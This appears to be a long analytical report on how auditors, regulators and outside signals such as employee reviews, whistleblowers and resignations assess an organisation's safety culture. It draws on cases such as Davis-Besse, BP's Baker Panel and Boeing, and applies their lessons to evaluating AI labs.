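The NRC calls an insight reliable when different assessors agree and valid when different methods agree. But agreement between methods is not criterion validity, and different methods can miss the same problem. For example, interviews would not have corrected the Snorre A survey if staff there saw dangerous shortcuts as normal. Records and technical inspections are a better check on such errors because they depend less on what staff believe.

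The inspection team produces written findings with no overall score. The NRC is most concerned if senior managers act against the expected standards, if one critical department is weak on several traits, or if most departments have some weakness in several traits. The team then tries to connect these weaknesses to the failures that prompted the inspection. For example, it might conclude that poor decision-making in operations contributed to a safety system being out of service.

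The NRC budgets 120–160 hours for reviewing the owner's safety culture assessment and 80–360 for its own culture work, out of about 3,000 for the whole inspection. The maximum for both, 520 hours, is only 13 weeks of work for one person. The team briefs the plant on its last day on site, and a public meeting follows about three weeks later. A separate report on whether the NRC should have noticed the decline earlier stays confidential.

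Nobody can easily test whether these audits predict accidents, because only plants already in trouble get the full version, and there are very few of them. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* puts 90 of the 95 American reactors in the best performance category for 2025 and the other five in the second, so none was in the category that triggers a full assessment.

The NRC is meanwhile reducing the routine inspections that could detect a decline. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says recent and proposed changes cut baseline inspection hours by 38%. The agency justifies this by the industry's improved performance since 2000. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records the Commission's decision to check how plants identify and fix problems only every three years, using teams with two fewer members and a narrower scope.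 Obadina and Siwy's slides, *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, appear to make reviews of obstacles to the free flow of information optional. The savings may be justified if plants are safer, but a culture audit that starts only after inspectors find serious problems will start later if they inspect less often.

### The Baker Panel and BP

In August 2005, five months after the Texas City explosion, the US Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent review of its safety culture. The board is a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't issue fines. BP agreed and paid for an 11-member panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel assessed how all five of BP's American refineries managed safety. It was not asked to establish who or what had caused the explosion.

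BP gave the panel access to the sites, internal documents and staff at every level, up to the chief executive. The panel and its staff carried out more than 700 interviews and surveyed roughly 7,500 employees and contractors. Technical consultants also examined how equipment was maintained and hazards were managed, so the panel could compare what people believed about safety with the condition of the refineries.

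In its January 2007 report, the Baker Panel concluded that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence of good process safety. It found significant weaknesses at all five refineries, though their cultures differed. Cherry Point, in Washington State, had a generally positive culture, but the panel found that managers at Texas City, Toledo and Whiting had not established a trusting and open relationship with the workforce. An audit of Texas City alone would not have shown how widespread the problem was.

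The panel published the full report, with ten recommendations. BP accepted them and appointed a panel member, Duane Wilson, as an independent expert to monitor its progress for five years and report to the board. But in 2009 the federal workplace-safety agency proposed a record $87 million in penalties at Texas City, mostly because it believed BP had not corrected hazards that it had agreed to fix after the explosion. The agency proposed another $3 million at Toledo in 2010. The panel had found poor relations between managers and workers at three refineries, including these two. The penalties fit that finding, but inspectors already had good reasons to look hard at both refineries.

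The panel had examined BP's refineries. Offshore drilling was a separate business, so the later blowout of BP's Macondo well, which destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig, is a poor test of the panel's work. But the blowout does show how narrow the panel's mandate was. An evaluator who reads "BP's safety culture" in a headline about the report could easily assume the report covered the whole company.

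Texas City had also had a culture audit just before the explosion. The refinery's manager hired a consultancy, Telos, which collected about 1,080 questionnaires and interviewed 112 people. In January 2005, Telos reported that workers had an exceptional fear of a catastrophe. The Chemical Safety Board later used the report as evidence that managers had known about serious problems. The consultants had understood the site well, but the explosion came two months after their report, which left very little time to repair a refinery after years of cost-cutting. No regulator or member of the public had seen the warning.

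### The expert panel on Boeing

After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress passed a law in 2020 that required an expert review of safety culture at manufacturers to which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of its work. Boeing employs engineers who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf. They are supposed to act for the regulator, but Boeing pays their salaries and needs the aircraft delivered.

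The FAA named 24 experts to the panel in January 2023. They reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, drew on seven surveys, conducted over 250 interviews and met employees at six company locations. That was far fewer interviews than at BP, even though Boeing was the larger company, but the panel had a narrower subject and could concentrate on the people who did delegated work.

The panel's February 2024 report contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Its best-known finding is a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over safety culture. Boeing's leaders had launched company-wide programmes and described them confidently, but many employees did not know what the programmes were for or how they worked. Some interviewees doubted that the internal reporting channels would protect them from retaliation.

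Gaps of this kind are common, but the interviews also helped to explain this one. Boeing had created policies, training and reporting systems, but kept changing them and made them too complicated for employees to follow. Reviewers who read only the documents could easily have given the company credit for each new programme.

The panel also looked at who controlled the careers of the engineers doing the FAA's work. Boeing had reorganised their management to reduce interference, but the panel found that the engineers could still face retaliation, including through decisions on salary and layoffs. An outsider can verify this structural weakness from an organisation chart and pay procedures, even if no engineer reports having suffered retaliation.

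On 5 January 2024, a fuselage panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Workers had reinstalled it at the factory without four bolts. The expert panel had not specifically investigated that production line, and it published its report after the accident, so the report doesn't count as a prediction. In late February the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for improving quality that took the expert panel's findings into account. Boeing delivered the plan in May.

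In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the engineers to approve a 737 MAX that the engineer had judged non-compliant, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. If the allegation is right, this happened around the time the panel was finishing its work, and it is the kind of interference the panel had warned about.

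### Bank supervisors

Bank supervisors already judge how office staff make decisions, as an evaluator of an AI lab would have to. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dutch central bank hired organisational psychologists and began examining the behaviour of boards directly. It describes the approach in its 2015 book *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*.

Its assessors read minutes and other documents, interview directors individually and then sit in on a board meeting. They watch who speaks, whether the chair invites disagreement and whether objections change the discussion. If every director claims in an interview to challenge the chief executive freely, but nobody does so in a three-hour meeting, the assessors can raise the contradiction with the board. They also look for the causes of behaviour, since silence might reflect fear of the chief executive or might mean that the directors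 settled the matter over dinner the night before.

Directors know they are being watched and have reason to look engaged, so a lively meeting is weak evidence of a healthy board. A meeting without any dissent is more informative, because nobody disagreed despite that incentive. An observer at an AI lab's release meeting could reason the same way.

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, relies more on numbers. In 2021 it trialled a staff survey on risk culture at ten general insurers, then extended it to other financial companies. Each company can compare its results with its peers', and APRA can use the results to decide where to look more closely. Because APRA asks many similar companies the same questions, it can tell whether a score is unusual, which the reviewers of Deepwater Horizon could not easily do.

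APRA has also investigated a single company in more depth. In 2017 it appointed three outsiders to examine Commonwealth Bank of Australia after a series of scandals, including alleged breaches of money-laundering law. Their 2018 report found that years of financial success had made the bank complacent about other risks, and that its senior leaders were too collegial to challenge each other properly. APRA published the report and made the bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital, which gave it a clearer financial reason to act on the findings than most culture audits do. APRA removed the requirement in two stages, in 2020 and 2022, as the bank fixed the problems.

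### Access, legal power and publication

| Audit | Access | Legal power | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC at troubled plants | Random interviews, meetings, minutes, pay and performance records | Regulator can order changes or a shutdown | Public meeting and inspection findings |
| Baker Panel | Five refineries, more than 700 interviews, internal documents | None of its own; BP agreed to cooperate | Full report |
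| Boeing panel | Six locations, more than 250 interviews, over 4,000 pages | The law required the review, but the panel could only recommend | Full report |
| Dutch and Australian bank supervisors | Board meetings or staff surveys | Supervisors can demand information and corrective action | Usually only general findings; the Commonwealth Bank report is an exception |

The Baker Panel got extensive access without legal powers, but BP had just lost 15 workers and was under heavy public pressure. A company with a clean record could have refused, or offered a shorter list of interviewees. Legal power matters most for an audit done before a disaster, when the company has the least to gain from cooperating.

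Confidentiality helps a bank supervisor learn more, but customers and investors then have to trust the supervisor's judgement without seeing the evidence. Directors would probably be more guarded if a transcript of their meeting might appear in a newspaper. A bank could also face a run if its supervisor publicly condemned its culture. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) suggests that AI developers include evidence of safety culture in the case they make to regulators, who would then face the same choice about what to publish. A regulator could publish which methods the auditors used, how they selected interviewees and what the company had to fix, while keeping the interview notes private. The Baker and Boeing reports disclosed at least that much, so readers could see the basis for the findings without learning who had said what.

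## How auditors miss a poor safety culture

No second panel repeated the interviews at BP's refineries or at Boeing, so readers of those reports cannot tell how much the findings depended on who did the assessment. Such assessments are not normally repeated. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, point out that organisations rely on safety audits even though relatively little research has studied how well they work.

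### Two assessors at one plant

Two bodies assess each American nuclear plant, which allows a rare comparison. In the early 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rated every plant based on 12 to 24 months of its own inspections. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry runs, sent a team for about two weeks. In December 1993 Public Citizen, a campaign group, compared the two bodies' reports on 56 facilities and found many disparities. A senator asked about one of the plants, Davis-Besse in Ohio, and the NRC replied with a detailed review in April 1994.

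According to Public Citizen, the NRC's assessment of Davis-Besse left out three of INPO's five criticisms and contradicted the other two. The NRC answered that the overall verdicts were in "substantial agreement", but conceded that two of INPO's criticisms, about late reports of equipment failures and inaccurate radiation-dose measurements, appeared in none of its own reports. Both had noticed poor communication among operators, but the NRC thought this too minor to include in its overall assessment. INPO also found that many radiation technicians did not know the lessons of past overexposures, whereas the NRC considered their knowledge generally good.

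The NRC was judging its own work, but it had a fair point that a two-week visit and 18 months of inspections will turn up different things. Even so, if two assessors both think a plant is good but find different faults, they will tell the owner to fix different things.

Agreement on the overall verdict is also easy to reach when nearly every plant gets a good one. If two assessors each approve 90% of plants at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance $p_e$. If the assessors actually agree on 90% of plants, then

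$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

which is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. No comparable figure appears to exist for culture audits of whole companies. The researchers who scored the White House commitments sometimes disagreed even on yes/no questions about published evidence, and auditors who choose their own interviewees and interpret the answers would probably agree less.

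### What inspectors thought of Davis-Besse

In early March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant were repairing a cracked nozzle on the reactor lid when the nozzle tipped sideways. Beside the nozzle they found a cavity the size of a pineapple. Acidic cooling water had leaked through the crack and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining, less than a third of an inch thick and not designed for that purpose, was holding back the water in the reactor. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, calls this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated that the lid would have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

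The corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years, even though two NRC inspectors worked at the plant and plenty of signs were visible.

| Sign of a leak | What people made of it at the time |
|---|---|
| Unexplained leakage rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25 | The NRC did not pursue it aggressively, because its limit was 1 gallon |
| Boric acid from the cooling water fouled the air coolers, which staff cleaned 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001 | The owner, FirstEnergy, treated cleaning as routine maintenance |
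| Rust particles collected in the filters of the radiation monitors | NRC inspectors called the problem a "distraction to plant personnel" |
| Rust-coloured acid deposits covered part of the reactor lid in 2000 | The NRC's inspectors assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the lid before restarting |

NRC officials regarded FirstEnergy as a "good performer". GAO found that this opinion led to fewer inspections and questions, while the regional office concentrated on plants with known problems. Focusing on those plants is a sensible way to use scarce inspectors, but it means that a mistaken good rating gets tested less often than a mistaken bad one. From 2000, new rules also restricted inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance. The leakage was within the limit, so inspectors left it out of their reports.

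Other reviewers did no better. Some noted the plant's long history of leaks and an earlier case of acid corrosion in a valve, but did not connect them with the other signs. INPO does not normally publish its evaluations, so outsiders cannot repeat Public Citizen's comparison for the years when the cavity was growing.

After the discovery, an NRC task force looked at the organisation as well as the lid. Its *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes managers who lacked a questioning attitude, tolerated degraded equipment for years and dealt with symptoms in order to protect production. Between 1991 and 2001, engineering spending fell by almost 60% after inflation, and the number of engineers dropped from 218 to 123. Staff did not always report problems, because whoever reported one often had to solve it.

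Hindsight may have influenced these findings, as at Snorre A, but the budget and staffing figures existed before 2002, and an auditor could have asked for them.

Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003) was an independent assessment, but FirstEnergy commissioned it only as part of its plan to restart the reactor. The NRC later reviewed 20 third-party assessments of the plant, and was not satisfied until 2009 that FirstEnergy had addressed the organisational problems.

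### Auditing the paperwork

Davis-Besse's own quality auditors reviewed the cleaning of the reactor lid during the refuelling shutdown in 2000. They praised the engineers for "noteworthy persistence" in making sure the lid was thoroughly clean. But the cleaning crew's equipment had been removed after the first day because the lid was due back on the reactor, and some managers knew that deposits remained. Two years later, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the lid.

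The auditors told the NRC task force that they had based their conclusion on a written report. They had not looked at the lid, watched the cleaning or viewed the videotapes. They had confirmed that somebody had recorded a problem and a response to it, but not that the problem was gone.

An NRC team made a similar mistake in February 2001, when it inspected how the plant identified and fixed problems. The team chose cases from a list of one-line summaries. The line about the lid mentioned only "boric acid leakage from the weep holes", and the team passed over it. The full entry described about 15 gallons of red-brown deposits, up to an inch and a half thick, and included photographs. But the plant produced thousands of entries a year, and no visiting team could have read them all.

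Auditors understandably prefer documents, because a missing signature is quicker to find and harder to dispute than a manager's lack of curiosity. If the checklist is generic, the company may then correct its forms without fixing the hazard. In *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits of safety audits?*, Le Coze and Dupre (2012) go further, arguing that the logic of auditing does not fit what investigations of major accidents have shown about complex systems.

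Davis-Besse only partly supports such a sweeping criticism. The best evidence of the corrosion was a document with pictures, and an auditor who had read it and then asked to see the reactor lid might have found the cavity two years earlier. Similarly, an auditor at an AI lab could pick a few completed safety tests, read the raw transcripts and rerun some of the tests, instead of checking that each test has a sign-off.

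### Who pays the auditor

Quality auditors at a plant work for its owner. Outside auditors usually depend on the company too, since it chooses them, pays them and decides whether to rehire them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat to see what happens when that dependence ends (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

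Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to have an outside firm measure their emissions in three seasons of the year and report to the state regulator. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were presumably skipping measurements, even though a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row and the regulator could decertify dishonest auditors.

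The trial covered 473 factories around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
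- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also checked a sample of factories under the old system. Some of the results are for dust from boilers. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
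| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to the re-check | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the dust limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that they were inventing numbers that would not attract attention. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining the trial.

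Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. This result is less secure than the one about reporting, because it came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest factories and shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. The dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the trial, it had disconnected the utilities of about one factory in ten. Honest audits might do much less to change a company that nobody can penalise.

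Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from a lab. They also call for new payment models and a body that audits the auditors. Gujarat already limited repeat contracts and certified its auditors, but false reports were still common. Disclosure and cooling-off rules will probably not be enough for AI labs either, unless auditors are paid independently and someone repeats part of their work.

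### Preparing for the visit

Even an honest, independent auditor can be misled if an organization stages good behavior for the audit. Factories in Gujarat knew the audit dates in advance under both systems, so they could switch on their filters or run their boilers gently for a day. The engineers who re-checked the readings came without warning. Under the new system, auditors still found readings within the limit about 5 percentage points more often than the engineers did. That gap includes the effects of both staging and any remaining dishonesty. Duflo and colleagues thought that factories facing honest auditors had, if anything, more reason to stage, so staging probably explains little of the 29-point gap under the old system.

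A lab can probably stage a good safety culture for an audit more easily than a factory can stage low emissions. The factory has to run its equipment differently to lower a reading, but a lab could postpone a contentious release meeting until the auditors have left, or remind staff of the official policy the week before the interviews. Auditors can reduce this problem by choosing interviewees at random and by asking about specific past decisions with known dates, whose outcomes staff can't change by rehearsing.

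Companies can also control what an inspector learns. In August 2001, the NRC asked plants like Davis-Besse to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year, which meant shutting down. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until Davis-Besse's next refuelling in the spring. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant, then accepted a date in mid-February after the company supplied more information. In 2006, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC to keep the plant running. The NRC had the legal power to demand information and shut the reactor, but it still relied on the company's description of the lid, which nobody could inspect thoroughly while the reactor was operating.

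### Whether better access and payment would be enough

Giving auditors a legal right of access and independent pay might prevent some of these failures. The Gujarat trial is good evidence for independent pay, at least as part of a package of changes. But Davis-Besse shows that inspectors with legal access and independence can still miss serious warning signs. The NRC's inspectors were at the plant for years, and FirstEnergy could neither choose nor dismiss them. One told GAO that he would not have considered the photographs of the lid significant, because he did not know what the rust and acid might indicate. The regional inspector who oversaw the 2000 shutdown was unaware of the NRC's own bulletins and letters about boric acid and corrosion, although the agency issued only about six such documents a year on all subjects. Auditors at an AI lab will need to know which odd results matter, and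 most people with that knowledge work for the labs.

The trial also depended on repeatable measurements, which culture audits lack. A second engineer can measure the same outlet with the same equipment, and if the two readings are far apart, the first auditor was probably careless or dishonest. If a second team interviews a lab's researchers and reaches a different verdict, either team could be right. The staff may also have changed their answers after discussing the first interviews. Paying culture auditors for agreement could even backfire, because the safest way to earn the bonus would be to guess what most people think of the lab and repeat it. At Davis-Besse in 2000, that would have meant calling FirstEnergy a good performer.

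A second assessor can re-check many of the facts behind a verdict on a lab's safety culture, such as whether the auditors selected interviewees at random, whether the minutes record the objection that the auditors quoted, and whether the lab closed a safety concern on the date it gave. If the second assessor re-checked a random 20% of such facts, an auditor who had invented ten of them would have an 89% chance ($1 - 0.8^{10}$) of having at least one re-checked. To test the judgement itself, a regulator could occasionally send two teams that do not confer and publish both verdicts, which would begin to supply the missing evidence on whether assessors agree.

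## What employee reviews, resignations and internal reports reveal about companies

Because employees are at a company all year, they can notice things that an auditor might miss in a few weeks there. Outsiders learn some of what employees know from online reviews, public resignations and tips to journalists or regulators. Employees also report problems to the company itself, through hotlines and other internal channels, but outsiders see those reports only if the company shares them.

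Most research on these signals is about predicting fraud and regulatory violations, not accidents. In one respect this makes it more relevant to an AI lab than the injury studies are, because managers usually choose to break a rule or let others break it.

### Online reviews and later misconduct

Glassdoor is a website where current and former employees anonymously rate an employer from one to five stars and describe its pros and cons. In *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2021) tested whether the wording of these reviews could predict corporate violations. Their dataset contained reviews of more than 4,000 public companies between 2008 and 2016, according to Wadds' *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*. The violations came from Violation Tracker, a database kept by the research group Good Jobs First, and ranged from accounting fraud to breaches of nuclear safety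 rules.

The researchers looked for words that were more common in reviews of companies that later had a violation than in reviews of similar companies that did not. They found obvious words, such as "harass" and "hostile", and less obvious ones, such as "bureaucracy" and "Saturday". Frequent mentions of Saturday may be a sign that a company pushes its staff hard. The researchers gave each word a weight, added the weights into an index for each company and year, and checked the index against cases they had not used to build it.

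Reviews of the American bank Wells Fargo show why a review's wording can matter more than its star rating. The bank's staff opened about two million fake accounts to meet sales targets. In 2012, a year before a newspaper exposed the practice, a reviewer wrote that "everyone lies about their numbers", yet gave the bank's culture at least four stars out of five. The index for Wells Fargo rose by more than two standard deviations between 2008 and 2013. Across all companies, culture ratings correlated with overall ratings at 0.83, so reviewers seem to have barely distinguished a company's culture from how much they liked working there.

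Adding the word index improved prediction only slightly. Campbell and Shang measured prediction by the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen offender than to a randomly chosen company that did not offend, so random guessing would score 50%. For repeat offenders, a model that used past violations, size, industry, press coverage and star ratings scored 80.0%, and including the index raised this to 81.7%. For criminal violations, the score rose from 78.7% to 80.7%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

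An outsider who already knows a company's record gains little from its employee reviews, but they are more useful when there is no record. Among companies without violations from 2008 to 2011, the review-based index in *Tone at the Bottom* rose at those that later became repeat offenders and fell at those that stayed clean. The index was also associated with later whistleblower complaints. Most AI labs have a short record, so they are more like the companies without violations than like a bank with a long list of fines.

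Star ratings also contain some information. *Corporate Culture and Financial Reporting Risk* (Ji, Rozenbaum and Welch, 2017) used 1.1 million ratings of American public companies and found that companies with lower ratings for job satisfaction and culture were more likely to face a shareholder lawsuit or a fraud enforcement action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Ratings from the year of the fraud and the year before it predicted enforcement, but ratings from the year after did not, which makes it less likely that the scandal caused the bad ratings. But only about one in a thousand of the 14,282 company-years involved an enforcement action, so the main result depends on roughly 14 cases.

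Zhou and Makridis (2019), in *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*, found that employees' ratings of their companies fell by 0.20 standard deviations while misconduct was under way. The fall came mainly from older employees, probable managers and people working in the same state as the headquarters, who were the most likely to know about the misconduct. When Zhou and Makridis added ratings to a model based on financial data, the share of misconduct cases in the quarter of company-years that the model ranked as riskiest rose from 61.54% to 84.62%. These percentages equal 8 and 11 cases out of 13, so the improvement may amount to three companies.

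### Who writes reviews, and who stays silent

Employees choose whether to write reviews, which creates selection bias because those who write differ from those who don't. Glassdoor reduces this bias by asking visitors to contribute a review before they can read more than a few. In *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, Marinescu, Klein and colleagues compared these prompted reviews with voluntary ones in a sample of 188,623. Voluntary reviewers were 4.3 percentage points more likely to give five stars and 1.4 points more likely to give one star. The two groups' average ratings differed by only 0.035 stars, but that was enough to change how some industries ranked.

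In a separate experiment, the same researchers required some online workers to review their main employer and let others decline. This time the voluntary reviews were too negative. An evaluator therefore can't correct for selection by subtracting a fixed amount from every company's rating.

Fear of retaliation also discourages employees from sharing negative information. Sockin and Sojourner (2020), in *What's the Inside Scoop?*, studied 6.6 million Glassdoor reviews and found that people who disguised their job title gave 0.38 fewer stars on average. People who wrote several negative reviews were more likely to hide their job title or location when reviewing a current employer or a small company. Reviews also leave out people who stay silent. In a survey of public-sector employees that Sockin and Sojourner cite, only 27% of those who had been mistreated at work had raised it, and two thirds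 of that group reported retaliation. A member of a ten-person safety team at an AI lab can hardly write an informative review without revealing who they are.

Employers can also ask staff for positive reviews. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* examined ratings of 8,500 companies with at least 100 reviews each (Fortune, 2019). It found unusual one-month spikes in positive reviews at more than 400 of them, or about one in twenty, including SpaceX, Slack and LinkedIn (LAist, *Not as transparent as advertised*). The average rating of Guaranteed Rate, a mortgage company, rose from 2.1 to 4.1 within a couple of months after its chief executive asked employees to post reviews (Newman, *Skewing Glassdoor Reviews*). Staff reported an email about their "collective responsibility to provide positive feedback".

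An evaluator can easily spot a campaign of that size by plotting reviews by date, because raising an average from 2.1 to 4.1 takes at least 2.2 new five-star reviews for every old one. A company that asks a few contented employees for reviews each month would be much harder to catch, and INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports that companies often approach only staff they know will praise them. In the 2023 version of their paper, Sockin and Sojourner found that higher ratings brought more job applications only to smaller companies, which gives those companies a particular reason to discourage criticism.

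Contracts can also bar employees from revealing information (non-disclosure agreements) or criticising the company (non-disparagement agreements). California, New Jersey and Illinois passed laws that stopped employers from using such agreements to hide illegal conduct at work. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) summarises what happened to Glassdoor reviews afterwards. Average ratings fell by about 6%, mentions of harassment rose by 24%, and reviewers wrote about 8% more under "cons" but no more under "pros". The fall in ratings came mainly from companies that already had low ones, so the agreements had apparently made bad employers look more like good ones.

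### Who exposes fraud, and how much stays hidden

Whistleblowers give outsiders more specific information than reviewers do. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, using about 800 news articles per case. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, journalists 13%, regulators outside finance (such as industry regulators) 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. The true share for employees may be higher, because some could have secretly tipped off a journalist or regulator who then got the credit.

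Employees hear about fraud through their ordinary work, but speaking up can put their jobs at risk. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Of those who gave their names, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

Money seems to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under an American law on fraud against the government, whistleblowers can collect between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers, and successful whistleblowers in this sample received $46.7 million on average. Such rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the legal protections Congress introduced for whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect.

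These figures cover only discovered frauds. To estimate the rest, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. About a fifth of large public companies had been its clients. After Enron's fraud came out in late 2001, these companies had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors searched them for further scandals.

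The researchers counted only frauds that had begun before this extra scrutiny. They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, which earlier studies supported. In a hypothetical case, frauds come to light at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies. If both groups had committed fraud equally often, normal scrutiny would have caught a third of what intense scrutiny caught. The study estimated that 33% of frauds were detected in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Even intense scrutiny probably missed some cases, so the true share may be lower. On these figures, about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

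Undetected fraud also weakens the research on reviews. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that bad ratings might predict which companies get caught rather than which commit fraud, because unhappy employees are more likely to report it. For example, if 100 of 1,000 companies with happy staff commit fraud, and 100 of 1,000 with unhappy staff do too, the fraud rates are the same. But if whistleblowers and others expose 25 of the frauds in the happy group and 50 in the unhappy group, low ratings will appear to predict fraud.

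### Why a low number of reports is ambiguous

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), the Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units and found that those whose nurses gave their managers and working relationships better ratings had more recorded medication errors. She had expected well-led teams to make fewer. An observer who did not know the error counts then visited the units and found that staff tended to discuss mistakes openly where counts were high and to fear blame where they were low. The sample is tiny, and the well-led units may really have made more errors, but the observer's account makes it more plausible that they hid fewer.

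In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch analysed reports to the internal hotlines of American public companies, using data from a firm that runs such hotlines. Companies whose staff used the hotline more went on to have fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. An increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less in settlements over the next three years.

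More reports may have helped managers fix problems before anyone sued. Perhaps well-run companies both advertise their hotlines and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. A busy hotline could also let a company settle complaints quietly, so that fewer reach court whether or not the underlying problem goes away. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator would have to follow some individual reports through to their outcomes.

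The laws that limited non-disclosure agreements give another reason not to treat complaints as a simple measure of bad conduct. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022), an earlier version of the Glassdoor study, found that work-related complaints to federal agencies rose after the laws took effect. *Building Human Capital* cites research finding that such laws substantially increased workplace-safety inspections prompted by whistleblowers. Yet an early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that workplace safety improved, so anyone judging by complaints alone would have wrongly concluded that it was getting worse.

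The number of internal reports can also fall because employees have given up on reporting. Sarnoff and Sayed built a theoretical model in which each report sets a precedent for how the organisation handles the next. In the model, an organisation can settle into a state where it never punishes harmful acts. Few people would keep reporting there, and outsiders couldn't tell its empty hotline from that of a company with nothing to report.

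Staff at AI labs under-report safety incidents, as workers on building sites under-report injuries, so an evaluator needs a second record that does not depend on people choosing to report. Suppose that a lab's software logs show that staff bypassed a safeguard 50 times in three months. If staff reported 40 of those cases, the internal channel works. If they reported five, an evaluator can't take a low number of reports as evidence that problems the software can't log, such as pressure to shorten a test, are rare.

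### Turnover

Evidence that staff turnover predicts misconduct is thin. Zhou and Makridis cite research by Choi and Gipper, who found that employees left companies at a higher rate during and after periods of fraudulent reporting. Departures after the fraud are easy to explain, because companies cut staff once their misreporting comes out. Departures during the fraud are more interesting, because outsiders did not yet know about it. But some of those employees may have left because wages at these companies were falling, without knowing about the fraud.

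Turnover is probably an even noisier signal at an AI lab, because competitors constantly try to hire its staff. Comparing teams within one lab removes some of that noise but leaves very small samples. Suppose 20% of a lab's staff leave in a year, including four of the ten people on its safety team. That is twice the lab's average rate, but if each team member had a 20% chance of leaving, at least four would leave about 12% of the time. An evaluator would learn more by asking the four why they left.

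### How much one resignation should change an evaluator's mind

Some people explain their reasons in public, as several researchers who left AI labs have done. How much an evaluator should infer depends on how often such resignations happen at labs with a poor safety culture and how often they happen at good ones. The first frequency divided by the second is called the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds the evaluator started with by this ratio:

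$$\frac{P(\text{poor} \mid \text{resignation})}{P(\text{good} \mid \text{resignation})} = \frac{P(\text{poor})}{P(\text{good})} \times \frac{P(\text{resignation} \mid \text{poor})}{P(\text{resignation} \mid \text{good})}$$

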